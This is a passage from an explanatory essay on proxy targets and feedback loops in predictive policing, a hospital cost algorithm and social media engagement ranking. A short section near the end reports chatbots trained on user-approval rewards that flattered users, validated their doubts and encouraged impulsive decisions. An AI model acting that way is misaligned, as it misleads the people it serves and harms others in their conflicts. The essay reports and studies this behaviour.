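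This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Nobody falsified a record, and the system correctly predicted where the next record would come from. But the first district gets a daily patrol that its level of crime does not justify, while the second gets no protection.

Real systems are less crude than this, so Ensign and colleagues studied a less extreme version. Their model is an urn in which red balls stand for records from district A and black balls for records from district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with 60% of the records therefore gets the patrol on about 60% of days. Ideally, each district's share of patrols would come to match its share of crime.

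If crime is equal, each district's share of patrols settles at a random value rather than at half. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution, a bell-like or flat curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With 11 red and 10 black, district A's final share will lie between about 42% and 63% roughly two times in three. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Collecting more data does not correct the imbalance, because the early random draws influence all the later ones.

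The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, B should get about 52% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead tends to 100%.

That proof concerns the very long run. By a rough calculation from the same equations, if each district starts with ten records, B would reach a 90% share only after hundreds of billions of records. For districts this similar, early luck affects the shares far more than the long-run drift does. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and the system discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. In a simulation with Oakland data, each record had a 1% chance of being removed every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the patrols ended up in an area that should have had 56.7% of them.

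Reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reported and discovered incidents count equally in that Oakland example, the formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. The error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. The loop is therefore a serious problem for drug offences and probably a minor one for burglary, which victims usually report.

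*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also suggests that the feedback loop is not inevitable. The study tested three systems on Baltimore crime data and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios, but not where the pattern of crime data changed enough to move police attention to other neighbourhoods.

#### Discounting what the police went looking for

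Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to incidents that police found because they were already there. In their model, police decide where to patrol by drawing a ball from an urn, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. If they discover a crime on patrol, they draw a second ball and add the new record only if its colour differs from the first. They therefore discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often they patrol that neighbourhood.

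Suppose a patrol spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and finds one crime a day in either area. The raw records would contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves nine each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to select. The police can apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct shares, although they remained noisy.

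The correction cannot help where the police never go. In the example with 11 and 10 records, it would discard all 100 new records, which prevents the runaway feedback but gives the police no information about the second district. To learn about it, they would need to send some patrols at random. The correction also assumes that officers discover the same share of crimes in both places. If they search people more readily in one neighbourhood, that bias stays in the data.

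### The Oakland simulation

The best-known evidence for the loop comes from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm published by PredPol's founders on Oakland's drug-crime records, then compared the places it selected with a synthetic population of likely drug users built from public health data. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The records already contained 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac simulated police finding extra crime in the targeted places, the forecasts moved even further from estimated drug use.

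PredPol told Mic, for the article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair objection to treating the Oakland study as a test of the commercial product, but it also concedes that police decisions can bias drug-crime data. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum answered that the Oakland data were a version of the police's crime reports. An officer can write a crime report after finding drugs, so a crime report may record a crime that the police discovered themselves.

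The Oakland algorithm worked as specified, forecasting where the police would record drug crime. This suggests that a working system could do harm, but no officer followed these forecasts, so they led to no arrests.

### Field trials in Los Angeles and Kent

PredPol's founders and colleagues tested its method on real crime. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided the map into boxes 150 metres square and estimated the rate of crime in each box at time *t* as

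λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

Here μ is the box's background rate, based on the past year of records. Each earlier crime, at time *tᵢ*, temporarily raises the forecast, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ sets the size of that effect, and ω sets how quickly it fades. Every new record in a box raises the next forecast there, although the formula contains nothing about residents' race or income.

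Between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and a human crime analyst each picked 20 boxes on a map per shift in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. A random draw decided which map the officers got that day, and they did not know there were two kinds. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, its boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1%, and randomly placed boxes would have contained 1.0%. In two districts of Kent, in England, where nobody sent the forecasts to patrols, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, and the analyst's contained 6.8% and 4.0%. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared in the same places the next day, compared with 27% of the analyst's.

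With average patrol time, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4% on days assigned to the algorithm and by 3.5% on days assigned to the analysts, though the second drop was not statistically significant. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* points out that several of the study's researchers held a financial stake in PredPol. Three researchers, two of them from the original team, later acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

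*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to compare arrests by ethnic group. The proportions of Black, Latino and white arrestees did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days (*p* = 0.70). On the algorithm's days, total arrests stayed level in two divisions and fell slightly in the third, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this increase to higher crime in those boxes, because arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill, at 8.5% against 14.9%.

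This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the analysts' arrests were fair. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Their adjustment for crime is a little circular, since officers who spend time in a box can add to its recorded crime.

The trial also could not have revealed much of a feedback loop. Both maps drew on the same police records, so a crime recorded on one of the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's map the next morning. The designers had also chosen crimes that victims mostly report, for which the loop should be weakest. The trial does show that the system predicted crime fairly well and concentrated arrests on particular blocks.

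### Where prediction did not help

#### Chicago's list

Chicago's first Strategic Subject List, from March 2013, named 426 people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the model counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. It used these counts to predict a person's risk of being killed, rather than their risk of killing someone. Staff then reviewed the ranking and sent names to the city's police district commanders, with almost no guidance on what to do about them.

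Over the next year, 3 of the 426 were killed, 233 times the rate for an average resident, so the model had identified people in unusual danger. But 402 of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were not on the list. Because the base rate of homicide is so low, even a large improvement in prediction identifies few of the victims.

Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list of likely victims with similar people who had been left off. Those on it were no less likely to be shot or killed, but were 39% more likely to have some recorded interaction with the police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The last figure rests on only nine arrests, but the police offered the plausible explanation that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

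The police told Fortune (2016) that the programme had since "evolved greatly". Its developers later said that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people on a newer version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The pilot, though, failed mainly at prevention. People on the list got more police attention but no measurable protection.

#### Plainfield's unused forecasts

Geolitica's crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were rarely correct. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the company's predictions from 2018 with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime's type, place and police shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

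Those percentages make the software look worse than it was, because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types during the period. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster would have scored about 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than choosing locations at random.

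The Plainfield police said they never used the software to direct patrols, and the data fit that account, since officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations. Because patrols did not follow the forecasts, there was no feedback loop and probably no harm to residents beyond the cost, which was $20,500 for the first year. The product did not work in Plainfield, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of one that does.

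### What commanders answer for

Many American police departments hold regular meetings, known as COMPSTAT, at which commanders account for crime in their areas. In Los Angeles the process centred on maps of the past seven days' crime, and officers called the resulting tactics "cops-on-the-dots". Mohler and colleagues note that most large forces use crime maps to allocate officers and evaluate past performance.

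A commander under this system has good reasons to keep following the map. Sending officers to a known trouble spot is easy to defend whatever happens. Sending them to a quiet area takes them away from that spot, and any crime they find will make the quiet area's figures worse. The map doesn't show unrecorded crimes, so no one at the meeting can see where they happened. However, a commander judged on falling crime may prefer officers not to write up minor offences, which would weaken the feedback loop between patrols and recorded crime.

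The Chicago pilot shows how such pressure can affect the data. Commanders told officers to make contact with people on the list, and the number of contact cards, the forms officers use to log encounters, went up. Saunders and colleagues suspect that some of the increase came from officers recording more of their encounters. Senior staff paid little attention to whether any of this prevented violence. More than two-thirds of the 48 COMPSTAT presentations the researchers observed did not mention the list.

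A department also cannot easily tell when its forecasts are wrong. Geolitica held that patrols in the predicted boxes deter crime, so a box without crime can count as successful deterrence, while a box with crime confirms the forecast. Telling a bad forecast from an effective patrol requires records of which boxes officers visited. When The Markup asked 38 departments for those records, only Plainfield supplied more than a couple of days' worth.

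Replacing one commander would change little, because the successor would inherit the same records and face the same meeting. A police chief could do more, for example by giving less weight to incidents that police discover themselves or by judging commanders partly on surveys of victims. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the loop is structural for the commander but much less so for the department.

### ShotSpotter and the callers who waited

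ShotSpotter can do harm without a feedback loop. It uses microphones on buildings and lampposts to detect gunfire and alert the police, and Chicago began installing it in 2017, eventually covering 12 of its 22 police districts. A 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares reports about 70 dispatches a day, which took about 75 hours of officers' time. Each alert had the same priority as the most urgent emergency calls, and officers searching a street for shell casings could not answer those calls.

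Districts got ShotSpotter sensors at different times, so Topper and Ferrazares could compare changes in response times between districts with and without them. The published version, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026), found that for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The draft found no significant change in gun violence, and it found larger delays when fewer officers were on duty, as one would expect if the alerts were using up their time.

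Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's ShotSpotter service in September 2024. According to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times to the most serious calls then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, about twice the drop elsewhere. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis ignores the seasons. The objection is reasonable, because the analysis compares six months that include summer with six that include winter. The other areas had the same winter, but busier districts may quiet down more in cold weather. Topper and Ferrazares's study is stronger evidence, and it also suggests that ShotSpotter slowed police responses.

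Supporters value the system for detecting shootings that nobody reports. By one estimate, only about 12% of gunfire leads to a call. "What about when there are no calls?" asked Peter Chico, a Chicago alderman and former police officer, in WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). His question is a good one, but it covers only the benefits of an alert, not what else the officers could have been doing.

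Of these policing cases, ShotSpotter is the clearest example of integration harm, the class that also includes Starbucks's scheduling software. False alarms would make the harm worse, but even accurate alerts take up officers' time. The people harmed had called the police about something else and had no way of knowing why nobody came.

Gunshot sensors can also make crime data reflect the police's own decisions. Plainfield's crime reports included ShotSpotter alerts. If a department logs these alerts as incidents, the districts it chose to monitor will accumulate records that districts without sensors cannot.

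### The case for prediction

Police have to choose where to patrol, and crime is concentrated in a few places. A study of 14 years of Seattle crime records found half of all recorded incidents on 4.5% of the city's blocks. If an algorithm doesn't choose where to patrol, an analyst or a sergeant will, usually from the same records. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of possible bias.

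The evidence that forecasts reduce crime is mixed. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found that police presence prompted by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction. After Atlanta tried PredPol in two zones, crime there fell by 8% and 9% while it rose elsewhere, but this was not a randomised trial. A randomised evaluation of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

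Officers in Elgin, Illinois, complained that the software predicted roughly what they would have predicted from experience. If they were right, that weakens the case for buying the software as much as the case for banning it. The software would add little to what officers already know, and without it they would still return to the places where they found crime before, which would keep the feedback loop going.

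The forecasts can also guide responses other than patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used a method that links crime to features of the landscape and found many aggravated assaults in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. These responses don't send more police to record crime in the same places, so they don't inflate the next year's forecast.

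### The European ban and current use

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some person-based prediction. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The ban has a narrow exception for people with a verifiable link to criminal activity. It also applies to private companies in some circumstances, such as when they act on behalf of the police.

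The ban leaves much predictive policing legal. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban predictions about companies and administrative offences. They also exclude forecasts of where crime will occur, unless someone uses the location data to profile a person. PredPol's maps would therefore generally fall outside the ban, although the feedback loop is best documented for place-based systems. Chicago's list is harder to classify. Everyone on it had an arrest record and staff reviewed the ranking, so a police force that copied it could argue that it did not rely solely on profiling.

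The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding.

In the United States, the original product is gone, but part of its business survives. Geolitica planned to shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. In May 2026, Chicago was still considering a new gunshot detection system, about 19 months after it began looking for one. Many departments are now buying AI for other work, such as drafting reports and analysing evidence (Watford, 2026, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*).

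Person-based prediction also continues at the federal level. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page covered a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime.

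## Content ranking and the gap between engagement and what users want

Crime records are a poor proxy for crime partly because they result from police decisions. But using a proxy as the target can do harm even when the data and predictions are accurate. For example, a widely used algorithm in American health care ranked patients by their predicted costs.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide whom to consider. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one algorithm's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the algorithm's input data and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with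 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

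Although sicker people generally cost more, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of reaching a clinic, lower trust in the health system and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Because the hospital spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, an algorithm that used spending to measure need was bound to understate their needs, even when it predicted spending accurately.

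To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital probably could not achieve that in practice, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had made its predictions. The new models they trained give a better idea of what changing the target would do. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% were Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, so the change would be worse for a hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients.

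The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. At equal risk scores, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, treat the case as a failure to perceive a risk. The developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it. The manufacturer helped to fix the problem once somebody pointed it out, which fits that reading. Its customers wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and a better target also helped them do that. Social media companies have also learned that their targets were flawed, but they had stronger reasons to keep them.

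### How a feed ranks posts

When somebody opens a social media app, the company first gathers candidates, which are posts from friends, groups and followed accounts and often from strangers too. For each candidate, a model predicts the probability that this user will react in various ways, such as liking the post, replying to it or sharing it. The company gives each kind of reaction a weight and adds up the results:

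score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here each *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction and each *w* is its weight. The app shows the posts in order of score. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

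Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it, so A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. For post B, both chances are 0.04, so it scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.44. B ranks first, even if users say in a survey that they would rather see A.

Somebody at the company has to decide how much a reply counts, and B overtakes A as soon as a reply counts for more than two likes. People reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they enjoy. More accurate predictions would not help, because the probabilities in the example could already be exactly right.

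### Facebook's 2018 weights

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, described the change using internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. If a reply is worth 30 likes, post B in the example would score 1.24 and post A would score 0.40.

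Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve well-being by encouraging people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The documents show that the company also had a commercial motive, since comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people would eventually stop using the site. CNN reported that staff built the first version of the formula in just over a month, although a Facebook spokeswoman said that it drew on a lot of research and that the company had tested several versions.

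The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse, and data scientists warned that the weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. According to a 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021), the change pushed up articles about abortion, religion and guns.

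Publishers and politicians noticed what the new formula rewarded. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the algorithm. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

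None of these sources was neutral. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an incentive to blame an algorithm. A 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages is also weak evidence, because it followed the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism. But the complaints came from several countries, and from both a media company and political parties, and they matched what Facebook's own data scientists were finding. They also describe a feedback loop, in which the ranking changes what people post and so changes what there is to rank.

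#### The angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as much as five likes when ranking posts. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that by 2019 the company's data scientists had found angry reactions to be much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

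Reason (2021) objected that "love" reactions had the same weight as angry ones and were about 25 times as common. The totals support this objection. The documents give weekly figures of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones, so at five points each, angry reactions supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources. But a post's position depends on its own points, and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts. When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, the company's data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

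This history does not look like misuse, and "accident" is a poor description too. Hoffmann classes some ranking systems as harm by design, such as those of Naver, Coupang and Amazon India, online marketplaces accused of rigging their rankings to favour their own products. By contrast, nothing in the Facebook documents suggests that anyone wanted an angrier site, but from 2018 onwards the company had detailed warnings that its site was becoming angrier.

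### Asking users about each tweet

The Facebook documents show what staff suspected, but they do not compare the algorithm's choices with what users wanted. Milli and colleagues made that comparison on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the top ten tweets in each of 806 users' algorithmic feeds, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

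The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings normally vary, and a difference of 0.2 usually counts as small.) Readers also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the selected tweets.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. So the gap between engagement and what people say they want was mostly about politics. The comparison held constant whom each person followed, so users' decisions to follow angry accounts can't explain the gap, although the algorithm may have influenced those decisions earlier.

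An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each participant's roughly twenty tweets according to which ones the participant said they wanted to see. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility fell almost entirely because the feeds contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

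The simulation may exaggerate the problem because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement. Even so, it suggests that stated preferences are another imperfect proxy. Readers may be content with a tweet that insults their opponents, and the ranking doesn't account for the opponents' views. A variant that broke ties by putting less hostile tweets first got better results.

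### What happens when researchers change the feed

In several experiments, researchers changed people's feeds and then measured their attitudes. Most of these experiments tracked affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Consenting users got feeds in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change over a period of up to three months.

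This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the algorithm is harmless. With the chronological feed, users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. If these changes push attitudes in different directions, their net effect could be close to zero.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed users' exposure to only one kind of content. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts on X (formerly Twitter) that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, it moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts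 felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. With only 1,256 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the range of plausible values for the first effect begins just above zero. The study did not test whether the effects lasted beyond the week.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off did not change their views, which suggests another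 reason why the Facebook and Instagram study found so little. Neither switch affected polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users then followed those activists. These users would still see the activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. If this explanation is right, an experiment that switches off an algorithm after years of use comes too late to detect its effect.

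The explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently. They were older and more often had a degree. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for personality. The rightward shift also can't be attributed confidently to optimizing for engagement, since the effects of X's algorithm may also depend on what its owner wants it to promote.

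Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest and broadest test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, but had no measurable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

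This modest result is probably real, because it is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found with a different method, but it could be due to chance, since the study tested ten outcomes. The alternative rankings also led users to report slightly fewer positive experiences, so a feed can improve relations between the parties while being a little less pleasant to read.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. Engagement-based ranking changes what people see, and moving hostile or constructive posts up or down changes how people feel about opponents by one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Switching to chronological order is too blunt a change to show that effect, and may come too late. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The experiments support him, but his colleagues had made the narrower complaint that the formula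 rewarded divisive posts.

All these studies changed the feeds of a few thousand people while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. If the main harm comes from what the ranking encourages people to post, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party said, no experiment of this kind can measure it. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, but nobody has shown how much larger.

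### Why a company keeps a flawed target

Facebook, which also owns Instagram, sells its users' attention to advertisers, and advertising brought in nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020. Engagement is also easy to measure because every visit produces new data on it, whereas few users ever answer a survey about a post. Any harm to political life falls largely on other people, much as the harm from low-cost shift schedules at Starbucks fell on the baristas.

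Facebook judged changes to its ranking partly by their effect on the target it was already optimizing, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which made that target harder to change. In the spring of 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to get further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

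Stepanov's team was trying to correct MSI. In the two-post example, putting A above B gives users the post they prefer but lowers the expected score of the top post from 0.44 to 0.20. If the company judges the change by that score, it looks like a loss of more than half. A correction that works will often fail such a test, because it is meant to remove engagement that the formula overvalued.

Money does not fully explain Facebook's ranking choices. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking, yet proposals to reduce their weight had failed in 2019. One staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the company preferred not to treat different emotions differently. Facebook had reason to be nervous, since senior Republicans had complained to it in June 2018 about changes to the algorithm. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign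 in 2016, said "healthy" was a cover word for showing people less conservative content. A formula that seems to count clicks impartially is easier to defend against such complaints than one that openly gives anger less weight.

A better target may not reduce engagement much either. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the six-month experiment, active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The first study was too small to detect a loss that a large company would notice, and the second covered only desktop computers. A firm worried about losing users to a rival could reasonably want more evidence, which it could collect itself, unlike outside researchers.

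#### Do clicks show what people want?

Companies can reply that engagement reflects what people choose, and that behavior is better evidence of what they want than survey answers. Many people say they want serious news but watch something lighter. Some of the evidence supports this reply. Users given chronological feeds spent less time on them, and Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. Rankings designed to be good for society made people's experience a little worse. About three-quarters of the users in the X experiment already had the algorithmic feed, but it was the default, so this is weak evidence that they preferred it.

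The reply works less well when one action can mean opposite things. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry reaction on things they disliked, but the algorithm showed similar posts more often to users who clicked it to see less of them. Ranking algorithms also influence later choices. Some people on X, for example, followed accounts because its algorithm had shown them those accounts. The company also learns nothing from a reader's click about the interests of the people a post attacks.

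Engagement is probably a fair guide to what people want when the posts are from friends or about hobbies or entertainment, but it is a poor guide when they are about politics.

### Chatbots that flatter

Chatbot developers also train their models to score well on a measure, called the reward, which is meant to reflect an answer's quality and usually comes from people's ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

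In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A small user trial had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted the positive results. A thumbs-up had much the same flaw as a Facebook like, because people also give it to answers that please them without helping them.

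This episode was closer to an accident than Facebook's was, because OpenAI did not expect the result and reversed it quickly, partly because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model. Facebook's users couldn't see which posts the ranking had left out. Milder flattery is harder to notice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who consulted a flattering model about a personal conflict became more certain they were right and less willing to make peace.

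Those participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so asking users what they want would not have revealed the problem. As with the tweets that insulted the other side, some of the harm falls on someone the company never asks, here the other person in the quarrel. To detect the problem, a developer would need to measure how people fare after the conversation.

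### Court cases over feed design

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over social media have challenged the design of the apps instead, including endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

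That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The New Mexico case was more about what the company said and how it protected children from abuse than about how it ranks posts, and neither jury had to decide whether engagement was the wrong target for ranking.

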